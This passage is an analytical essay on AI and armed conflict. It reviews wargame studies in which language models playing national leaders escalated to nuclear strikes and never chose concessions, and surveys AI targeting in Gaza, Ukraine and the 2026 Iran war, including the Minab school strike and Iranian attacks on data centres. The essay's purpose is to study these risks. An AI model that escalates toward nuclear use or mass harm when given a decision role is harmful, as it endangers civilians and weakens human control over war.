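In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the rival's next move, announced what they would do, and then chose their actual move from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. If a model chose a nuclear option, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. Only that model learned that this had been an accident.

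Both sides used nuclear signalling, such as alerts, threats or a test explosion, in 95% of the study's games (20 out of 21). In a separate result, at least one side reached the level of a nuclear strike on a military target, also in 95% of games. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, reports this second result as tactical nuclear use.

Even the second figure may overstate how often a nuclear weapon went off. On Payne's scale, a threat to destroy cities ranks above a limited strike, so a game counts as "use" if a model made that threat without first launching a strike. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

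| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's 14 appearances | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row covers three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one and a series of limited strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war.

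The rules of the game encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not count against the winner. An all-out attack could also end the game at once, before the victim had another turn to retaliate. Real nuclear powers have a second-strike capability, which lets them retaliate after such an attack.

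The descriptions of the crises also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini deliberately chose all-out war on the fourth turn of that scenario, which was close to following instructions.

In roughly 650 choices, the models never chose any of the eight concessions among their 30 options, which Payne found alarming. He suggests that training may have taught them how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that a concession meant losing territory, and the scenarios described appearing weak as disastrous.

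Two of the seven scenarios bear on preventive war because they described one state as rising and the other as declining. Payne reports that in every game using these scenarios, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted. This is weak evidence that AI would start preventive wars, because the models playing the rising state had been told that this was its moment, and those playing the declining state that backing down would bring challenges everywhere. In one game, Claude justified an attack by citing the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again.

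The models' misjudgements of each other are more interesting because they were not scripted. GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, and its rivals learned to discount its threats. In one crisis, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won the game, which ended after turn 12. In two other games, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back just before all-out nuclear war broke out. The models had the record of each other's recent moves but failed to predict what a desperate opponent would do, as did the German officials who expected Russia to bluster in 1914.

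### Earlier games with AI players

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier, similar experiment with older models. Eight invented countries interacted over 14 simulated days. Each day, a model chose actions for each country from a list of 27, including trade deals, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The researchers ran ten simulations for each combination of five models and three starting situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150.

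They scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear attack, and averaged the totals across countries. GPT-3.5 escalated most in the neutral situation, where its average score rose from about 10 to 26. All the models tended to build up their armed forces, even when nobody had attacked anyone. Nuclear attacks were rare. They made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and of Llama-2-Chat's in the neutral situation, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose them.

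"Never" here means not once in 30 simulations per model. A model that had a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war in each simulation would still have about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of starting none in 30.

Rivera and colleagues write that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than AI models. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared the two directly by giving the same crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models. Each model imitated whole teams of experts in 80 games per version. In the scenario, an American aircraft carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. The players first decide how the navy may use a new AI weapon. The president then uses the weapon regardless of their advice, it misfires and kills Chinese crew members, and the players have to respond to China's reaction.

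Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less on this measure. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless the Chinese fired first, which made them look less warlike in that respect. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon pick out targets.

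The experts were not especially peaceful either. Lamparth and colleagues asked the models to write out a discussion among the team members before deciding, and the longer the discussion, the more aggressive the decisions became. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this brought the decisions closer to those of the real experts. But the imaginary team members hardly ever disagreed, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers described them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so these models are a poor guide to how a particular foreign leader would behave.

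### Where the escalation comes from

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. They concluded that nobody knows what causes AI escalation.

Rivera and colleagues suspect that models escalate because they learn from a scholarly literature that covers how crises escalate much more than how they calm down. Payne thinks models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The rules of the games could also cause the escalation. One test would be to replay Payne's crises with a rule that any nuclear strike makes both sides lose. If the models then stopped using nuclear weapons, the original results would be better evidence about the game's scoring than about AI.

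*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates an AI that plays the enemy in a NATO exercise about an Arctic crisis. If such programs escalate more readily than real governments, officers who train against them may learn to expect attacks that would never come.

A more basic objection is that no government lets a language model decide on war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that nuclear use will always be a political decision, so AI will not have the role these studies give it. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but replies that armed forces already use AI for intelligence and to support decisions, and that AI may come to help them choose targets and judge how far a crisis has escalated. That argument depends most on how people respond to a rival's AI and to advice from their own.

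### When players don't know how good the rival's AI is

In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, Jensen, Atalan and Macias describe an experiment on the first of these questions. In early 2023 they ran games with 29 people who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led Green State, whose ally, Orange State, had a dispute at sea with a nuclear power called Purple State. The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups, whose briefings differed only in their information about Purple's AI. One group learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces, intelligence services and decision-making, while the other knew only that Purple had AI.

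Purple's moves followed a script that escalated regardless of what the players did. In the first round there was only a crisis. In the second, Purple fired missiles at Orange's bases and killed four of Green's military advisers. In the third, it attacked Green's own radars, satellites, ports and airfields with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

Whether a group knew about Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference in the first two rounds. Both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, and both rated the risk of nuclear escalation about the same throughout. But in the third round, the group that did not know about Purple's AI chose a significantly stronger conventional response. Its members argued that they had to escalate to stop the war from growing.

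The two groups may also have differed in the signals they sent at the start, though the difference in overall strength was not statistically significant. The informed group chose the mildest signals ten times and the uninformed group four times, while the uninformed group more often chose medium ones (60% of its choices, against 36%). The informed players thought Purple's AI would detect a weak signal. A player who doesn't know what the rival's software can detect has a reason to send a stronger one.

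CSIS concludes that AI is not inherently escalatory, but a study of 29 people can miss all but very large effects. Players also discussed each move with their group, so one persuasive person could sway the others. The single significant result could also be a false alarm, because CSIS reports six main comparisons. If AI made no difference and each test had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one of six independent tests would look significant would be about one in four (1 − 0.95^6).

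The players became more aggressive only after the rival had bombed their country. If the result is real, not knowing about an enemy's AI may therefore make a war larger without making it more likely to begin.

### Who trusts the machine too much?

Officials can also misjudge their own AI. *Automation bias* is the habit of accepting a machine's advice too readily, and *algorithm aversion* is the habit of rejecting it even when it is good. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI.

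People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. When a government first introduces its officials to AI, they may therefore rely on it too much for a time, before they have seen it fail.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a follow-up, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and judged AI more accurately. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population and argues that training can reduce the danger.

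That result is encouraging for anyone who expects armies to learn to use AI sensibly, but the comparison does not prove that training made the difference. West Point selects its students carefully, so they may have been better at this before they arrived. The cadets identifying aircraft also did not face an enemy trying to fool the software, or a general who wanted an answer in a minute. *What is Human in Judgment?* points out that flawed AI can cause harm even when the operator has no automation bias, for instance if senior officers field a bad system and order everyone to use it.

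### Nobody has varied the AI gap

None of these studies directly tested whether unequal access to AI leads to war. To do that, researchers would run the same crisis several times, give the two sides equal AI in some games and very unequal AI in others, and count how often the players fight.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What happened to the gap between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | The scenario, the deadline and the models that played | One state's technological lead stayed the same in every game |
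| Rivera and colleagues | The model and the opening events | All eight countries used the same model in each game |
| Lamparth and colleagues | The accuracy of an American AI weapon, the crew's training and China's attitude | The rival's AI did not change |
| CSIS | Whether players knew how far the rival used AI | The rival's actual level did not change |

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment had no rival state. In Payne's games, the models replaced the leaders, so although different models often faced each other, AI was not a resource that one leader had and the other lacked. Payne also did not tell the players that one side had the better AI.

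Lamparth and colleagues came closest, by telling some teams that their AI weapon was very accurate and others that it was not. Neither the weapon's stated accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically detectable effect on the experts' choices, but China's level of hostility did. With only 48 teams, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect of accuracy.

CSIS says that future games should compare different levels of AI, including none. Researchers would need eight versions of a crisis to vary the size of the gap, the players' knowledge of it and the presence of agreed rules all at once. With 20 teams for each version, they would need 160 teams, more than three times as many as Lamparth and colleagues assembled. Language models could play thousands of such games cheaply, but the results would be convincing only if the models behaved like the people they stood in for.

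### Do instructions and training reduce escalation?

The games provide a little more evidence about doctrine. Lamparth and colleagues ran their crisis with and without three priorities from the president: first protect American lives, then limit damage to the ships, then avoid escalating the crisis with China. The priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. They made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to choose the order to hold fire unless fired upon.

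The models had not necessarily disobeyed. Shooting first may protect sailors, and the president had ranked protecting sailors above avoiding escalation. When an order ranks its aims but doesn't specify how much of a lower one a commander may sacrifice for a higher one, the person or model receiving it has to make the hardest judgement.

Other instructions seem to work better. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to the wargame from an earlier study and found that they substantially reduced escalation. Together with the result about the president's priorities, this suggests that a rule's wording can determine whether it reduces or increases escalation, and that armed forces can find out which by testing several versions beforehand.

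Training changes a model's behaviour as well. Rivera and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of its actions, compared with none for the finished GPT-4. This version was also worse at following instructions in general, so some of those attacks may reflect confusion rather than aggression.

But restraint learned in training may not hold under pressure. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in only 17% of its appearances. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight and reached that level every time. Payne accepts that he cannot fully isolate the effect of the deadline, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. He suspects that training gave the model a high threshold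 for escalation rather than a fixed limit. Officials who had tested it only in crises without a deadline would have approved it as a cautious adviser and discovered only in an emergency how far it would escalate.

GPT-5.2's four defeats also show what may happen when only one side holds back. Its opponents escalated because they predicted that it would not. When it played against itself in a crisis without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one slowly lost a little ground. That was a single game, under rules that punished restraint. A real state that holds back still has its missiles, and a rival that exploits its restraint risks misjudging how long that restraint will last.

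## How do an AI gap and missing doctrine change the way wars are fought?

In Gaza, one side had far better AI than the other. In Ukraine, both sides had some and quickly copied each other. In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States and Israel had a large lead in AI, and Iran struck data centres in neighbouring countries. Comparing these wars cannot isolate the effect of AI, because in Gaza and Iran the side with better AI also had far better aircraft, bombs and satellites.

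### Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel's air force used two decision-support systems to help it bomb Gaza: Gospel, which recommended buildings to attack, and Lavender, which focused on people. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes both as systems that combine satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to help with high-precision targeting.

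In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published a much darker account, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter, and more than 100 for a senior commander.

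If those figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and a 20-second check would have caught few of them.

Israel's military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. A database that scores people could fit both the army's description and the officers'. The dispute is over what analysts did with the results, and the public has only the officers' and the army's accounts of that.

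Civilian harm in Gaza is better documented than AI's role in causing it. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025, without separating fighters from civilians. The UN human rights office verified 8,119 deaths from the early months of the war and found that nearly 70% were women and children. No published records show how many of these people died because of a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel.

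Commanders, not software, decided how many civilian deaths to accept. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. But software affected how often officers could use that permission, because an army that runs out of targets has to stop or slow down, however permissive its rules are. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's armed forces, said that analysts once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while an AI system produced 100 a day in the 2021 fighting.

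### Ukraine

When Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine had a smaller army but had help from Western technology companies. According to the Belfer Center, Ukraine used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. This helped Ukrainian forces hit Russian positions from long range when they liberated Kherson.

Russia has fielded AI-guided weapons without a leading AI industry. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that Russia's Lancet drones use small computer modules from the American company Nvidia to recognise targets in the last phase of flight. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. The war has cut the time needed to develop such systems from years to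 months, though neither side has fielded fully autonomous swarms. Recognising a tank takes a much smaller program than running a chatbot does, so a lead in the largest models gave little advantage at the front.

In *AI & Drones* (Schmidt and Gardels), Eric Schmidt claims that Ukrainian drone units caused 96% of Russian casualties in March 2026. Schmidt has a stake in the subject because he has supplied drone technology to Ukraine through his own ventures. Most of those drones had human pilots, but jamming pushes both armies towards more autonomy, because a drone that loses its radio link must either abandon the attack or finish it by itself. Schmidt expects every serious army to choose drones that finish the attack.

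He also warns of an "asymmetry of restraint". If one side's drones wait for a person to approve each shot and the other side's do not, the cautious side may lose soldiers and abandon its rule. He compares this with poison gas in the First World War, which both sides used once one had started. The Second World War weakens the comparison, because the European powers had gas then too but did not use it against each other on the battlefield, expecting retaliation in kind. A drone that fires without approval gives its enemy less reason to hold back, because it is harder to recognise than a cloud of gas.

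Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because soldiers camouflage them (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026).

The war has been long and destructive even though the two sides are roughly equal in drones. Cheap drones and constant surveillance cause ruinous losses in massed attacks with armoured vehicles, so both armies find it hard to advance.

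### How the United States used AI against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and more than 5,500 by 11 March, according to DefenseScoop. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after a month at 13,000.

Their main AI tool was the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. Military Times reports that it combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. Anthropic's Claude ranked the targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. This use came one day after the government announced its break with Anthropic. The company's ban on fully autonomous weapons did not cover strikes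 that people approved.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and that people always made the final decision. A spokesman told Jewish World Review that AI did the first screening of incoming data and left analysts free to verify it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that speed matters to the officers because they hoped repeated strikes would stop Iran from rebuilding what they had destroyed.

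Nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of targets had been "mostly exhausted". Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. The software could identify more targets, but it was never meant to work out what would make Iran stop fighting.

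### The school in Minab

Two of the Tomahawk missiles fired on the first day hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that walls separated the school from the base by 2017 and that a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the database still listed the site as a military facility in 2026.

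The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so what is known about it comes from anonymous officials. The Hindustan Times article *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they told Bloomberg the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to check targets, and that the government had cut the staff who work to protect civilians. They also said some officers relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

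In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former officers and others familiar with the campaign held a different view. They said the compound had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Software that compares new satellite images with old ones might have detected the walls. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

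The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no report shows an AI choosing the school by itself. People entered the wrong label years earlier, and nobody removed it during a rushed review. If officers thought Maven would catch outdated data and Palantir thought the officers would, nobody was checking for it. This is a gap in doctrine, and a rule that no officer may approve a fixed target without a recent image would have required no new technology.

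Speed increased the harm such a gap could do. If 1% of the entries in a database are wrong, an army that strikes 20 targets a day makes a mistake every five days. At 1,000 targets a day, it makes ten mistakes on the first day, with no time to learn from any of them. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate.

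### Does less risk make force easier to choose?

A government with good AI and many drones can hit more targets, act sooner and risk fewer of its own soldiers, so it might use force more readily. *How AI is changing the nature of war and conflict* (Dodwell, 2026) quotes a warning in the latest Global Peace Index, an annual ranking of countries, that AI is "lowering the marginal cost of lethality". The index also records 61 active conflicts involving states, the most since the Second World War, but it does not show that AI caused any of them.

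The Belfer Center argues that cheap autonomous weapons make a state's threats more credible, because it can carry them out without mobilising a large army. War could become less likely if weak states believe these threats and give in, or more likely if strong states make more threats because they are easier to carry out.

The longest record is of remotely piloted drones, which are not AI weapons but keep soldiers out of danger. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 563 American strikes, mostly by drones, in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under President Obama, compared with 57 under President Bush. Drones made frequent strikes practical in countries where the United States did not want to send troops. But the count cannot show how many of these strikes replaced raids or attacks by piloted aircraft that would otherwise have happened.

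Experiments suggest that drones may make a first use of force easier but escalation less likely. In survey experiments by James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, Americans were somewhat more willing to support an operation carried out by drones than one that put ground troops at risk. Erik Lin-Greenberg found in wargames that players retaliated less when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft.

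None of this shows that drones have caused more wars. Governments also found low-risk wars attractive before they had AI. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 with piloted aircraft and missiles, and lost nobody in combat. The United States would have had a similar advantage over Iran without Maven. AI may have made an air war look quicker or more decisive, the kind of hope O'Hanlon warned about, but nobody has shown that it changed the decision in February 2026.

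### What the weaker side does in reply

A state with worse AI can compete in other ways. Some have already been used in war, while others are still predictions.

| Response | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Cheap weapons in large numbers | Observed in Ukraine and in Iran's attacks on the Gulf states |
| Hiding from sensors | Observed: camouflage in Ukraine, tunnels in Gaza |
| Strikes on data centres | Observed in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, with unknown military effect |
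| Proxies | Observed, but much older than AI |
| Cyberattacks that corrupt the enemy's AI | Conjecture |
| Greater reliance on nuclear weapons | Conjecture |

Mass production has had the largest visible effect. Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates alone, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Schmidt and Gardels discuss a hypothetical defence that stops 97% of such attacks. Of 2,800, it would still let 84 through, enough to burn oil terminals and frighten ship insurers.

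Schmidt adds that Russia aims to build 1,000 Shahed drones a day, whereas Lockheed Martin made 600 Patriot interceptors in a year. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since defenders also stop drones with guns, jammers and cheaper interceptors. But a poorer state can still exhaust a richer one by mass-producing drones, without matching its software.

Iran also helps allied groups fight. Kempkey and colleagues describe Iran learning from its drones' performance in Ukraine and passing improved systems to Hezbollah and the Houthis. Iran supported such groups long before the AI gap existed, so the gap does not explain this support, but cheap drones make the groups more dangerous.

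Hackers take part in most modern wars, sometimes on the stronger side. As Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's army used. A weaker state might try to feed false data into a stronger one's targeting system. A single wrong entry can do great damage, as it did at Minab, where the error was in an American database and no hacker had caused it.

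The nuclear response is harder to judge. A state that cannot protect its leaders from a strike on the first day of a war might conclude that only nuclear weapons would keep it safe, and a state that already has them might threaten to use them sooner. Russia widened its published conditions for nuclear use in November 2024, but it was reacting to Western support for Ukraine rather than to a gap in AI.

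#### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iran began hitting data centres the day after the war started. Amazon, whose cloud division rents computing power to other companies, confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the Emirates and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which rates data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

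Iran presented the attack on the Bahrain site as deliberate. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Iran's Fars news agency as saying that Iran wanted "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's armed forces. The American military runs some of its work, including its use of Claude, on Amazon's cloud, but no outside observer has established whether the attacks interrupted any of it. The attacks did take banks, payment systems and delivery apps offline.

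A data centre is an easy target because its cooling units stand outside, and an attacker can shut it down by hitting them alone. Cloud companies keep copies of data in separate groups of buildings so that a fire in one does not destroy everything, but a war can damage several groups at once. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that a second group in Bahrain failed in April and took the whole region offline. Most customers had already moved by September, when Amazon said it could not recover data stored only there or only in one of its three groups in the Emirates.

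Other Iranian claims are less certain. On 21 July the Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's central site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026) could not verify the claim (*Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*).

The attacks may have affected the future AI gap more than they affected the war. The Emirates had planned one of the world's largest AI data centres, with OpenAI as its first tenant, but six months after the strikes OpenAI had still not signed a lease. Officials have talked about building underground or surrounding the computers with drone defences, either of which would add to the cost. Iran cannot build comparable data centres, but it can make them more expensive to own in neighbouring countries, which it cannot do in Virginia or Texas.

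### Could a smaller war draw in the great powers?

Iran's drones hit countries that had not attacked it, because they hosted American bases. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher quoted by Kahn, thinks local wars could spread further in this way as armies try to hit the distant command posts and data centres that control uncrewed weapons.

Most research on AI and war concerns direct conflict between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether other wars, including civil wars and attacks by a great power on a weaker state, are much less important as sources of catastrophe, or come within a factor of ten of great-power conflict. They also consider terrorism and loss of control over AI, but the part on great-power war is the most relevant here.

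They break the risk into steps and judge which way AI would move each one. One model multiplies four quantities: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often they fail to calm the crisis. As an invented example, suppose there are 60 smaller wars, great powers take opposite sides in a fifth of them, and a tenth of those create pressure to escalate. If diplomats calm 95% of these crises, the model gives an average of 60 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.06 great-power wars. If they calm 90%, the average doubles to 0.12. A modest loss of skill or time in a crisis could therefore raise the risk as much as doubling the number of smaller wars.

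A second model estimates how badly smaller wars damage relations between great powers in general, without tracing the chain of events. Together the models cover three pathways.

| Pathway | Example | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers back opposite sides and come into conflict | Chinese pressure on Philippine ships, which could trigger an American treaty commitment | Somewhat likely to raise the risk, perhaps only slightly |
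| Smaller wars damage trust, norms and alliances | Governments in the Sahel expelling French forces and turning to Russia | A destabilising effect is somewhat likely now and likely later |
| Smaller wars serve as tests for AI weapons | Ukraine | Faster arms competition is likely; more great-power war is plausible but uncertain |

These judgements give the chance that a risk will rise, not the size of the increase. The researchers use a British intelligence scale on which "likely" means a 55–75% chance. Someone could be 70% sure that AI makes such a war more likely and still think the increase is tiny. "Somewhat likely" is not on the British scale, so it has no fixed number. The paper does not estimate the risk of direct great-power conflict, so readers cannot use it to tell whether the risk from smaller wars is within a factor of ten of that risk.

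The researchers acknowledge another problem with treating the pathways as independent. Tests in Ukraine may give a proxy better drones, and the proxy may then draw its patron into a confrontation. Adding up separate judgements would miss this link between pathways. It may also count the same trend twice, because the spread of AI drives several pathways at once. The researchers do not say which error is larger.

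The strongest evidence against them is that the Cold War included dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They reply that the danger was high but the superpowers managed it, helped by hotlines, hours to decide, and some distance between patrons and proxies. They cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984. Those alarms show that the period was dangerous, but not that proxy wars caused the danger. Still, the absence of a superpower war doesn't prove that the risk from proxy wars was low. If each of 40 proxy wars had had a 7% chance of setting off a superpower war, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none.

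The finding that no smaller war became a great-power war also depends on how "great power" is defined. American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea for more than two years. If China was already a great power in 1950, at least one smaller war did become a great-power war, and AI played no part in it.

AI could weaken the old safeguards. An autonomous weapon in a proxy war might hit a great power's ship by mistake, or a convincing fake video might reach a president before anyone could check it. AI could also strengthen the safeguards through better early warning. Kempkey and colleagues add that proxies sometimes restrain their patrons. For example, Russia kept its conflict with the West limited while it worked through separatists in eastern Ukraine, and the confrontation grew sharply when its own army invaded in 2022.

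### Politics or AI?

Most of what went wrong in these wars has happened before. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, without AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor recalls that American leaders also ran out of targets in Korea and Afghanistan. Governments chose to attack Iran, to hurry the first strikes, to cut the staff who protect civilians and to accept many civilian deaths in Gaza, and different leaders with the same software could have fought differently.

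RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says that people alone could not have hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. But Cooper described the opening assault as nearly double the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003, when armed forces had nothing like Maven. On that comparison, AI and every other improvement over 23 years together nearly doubled the scale of an opening assault, which is a large change in how a war is fought, though small compared with the decision to start it.

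AI also affects what leaders think they can order, so politics does not explain everything. A president who hears that his staff need three weeks to check the targets may wait or choose fewer targets. If software seems to cut this to a few days, he can demand an overwhelming attack at once, and officers who want more time have a harder case to make. A rule that tolerates 20 civilian deaths per strike also allows more deaths in total when targets hardly ever run out.

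Governments could use the same technology to be more careful. After Minab became public, Palantir built tools that re-examine old intelligence and flag anything that should disqualify a target. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them".

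## Would sharing AI, promising restraint or agreeing rules lower the risk?

Whether a proposal lowers the risk of war depends on which cause it addresses: an expected shift in power, misjudgement or missing doctrine. For example, if the United States published detailed tests of all its military AI, a rival that had overestimated American AI would be relieved. But the tests would leave a rival with the same reason to attack if it had judged American AI correctly and feared how much stronger that AI would be in two years.

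### Sharing the technology

Sharing AI reduces the shift in power. In the strait example, the declining state attacks because its chance of winning will fall to 0.1, which would leave it with nothing next year. Suppose the rising state shared enough technology to keep that chance at 0.2. The two states would still be far from equal, but the declining state could expect 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 next year. Together with all of this year's tolls, that equals the 1.1 it could get by attacking, so it could accept peace. The rising state would keep 0.9, more than the 0.7 it would get from a war.

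Most proposals for sharing AI concern allies and poorer countries, not rivals. In 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for countries that lack computing power, data and skills. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and President Trump ordered his officials to promote exports of American AI, from chips to finished applications. Such programmes might help a small state protect its networks and so make it harder to attack. But they do little to reduce the fear that China and America have of each other's AI. Sharing with allies could make this fear worse, because the rival would then face several well-equipped states instead of one.

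The main objection to sharing is misuse. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that great-power war is a smaller threat from AGI than the risk that it could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or run campaigns that turn a society against itself. The more governments hold a dangerous model, the more likely one of them is to lose control of it. If each has an independent 1% chance of losing control in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 3% with three holders and about 40% with fifty.

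Something similar happened with nuclear energy. From 1953 the United States promoted civilian nuclear technology abroad through its Atoms for Peace programme. Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor and called the test a peaceful explosion.

A leading state could make sharing AI less dangerous by letting other states use a model only on the leader's servers, where the leader can refuse dangerous requests. But the leader could also cut off access in a crisis, so this would do little to reassure a state that fears the leader. A state that receives the model itself can keep it, and the leader can't take it back if the state misuses it. The safest way to share therefore does the least to ease fears of a future shift in power. A leader could also share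 only fixes for the software flaws its AI finds, though attackers can learn from each published fix where unpatched systems are weak.

By late 2026 American policy was moving away from sharing AI. Trump said on 20 November that the government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Four days earlier the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that keeping America's lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers already use.

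### Promising not to use a lead

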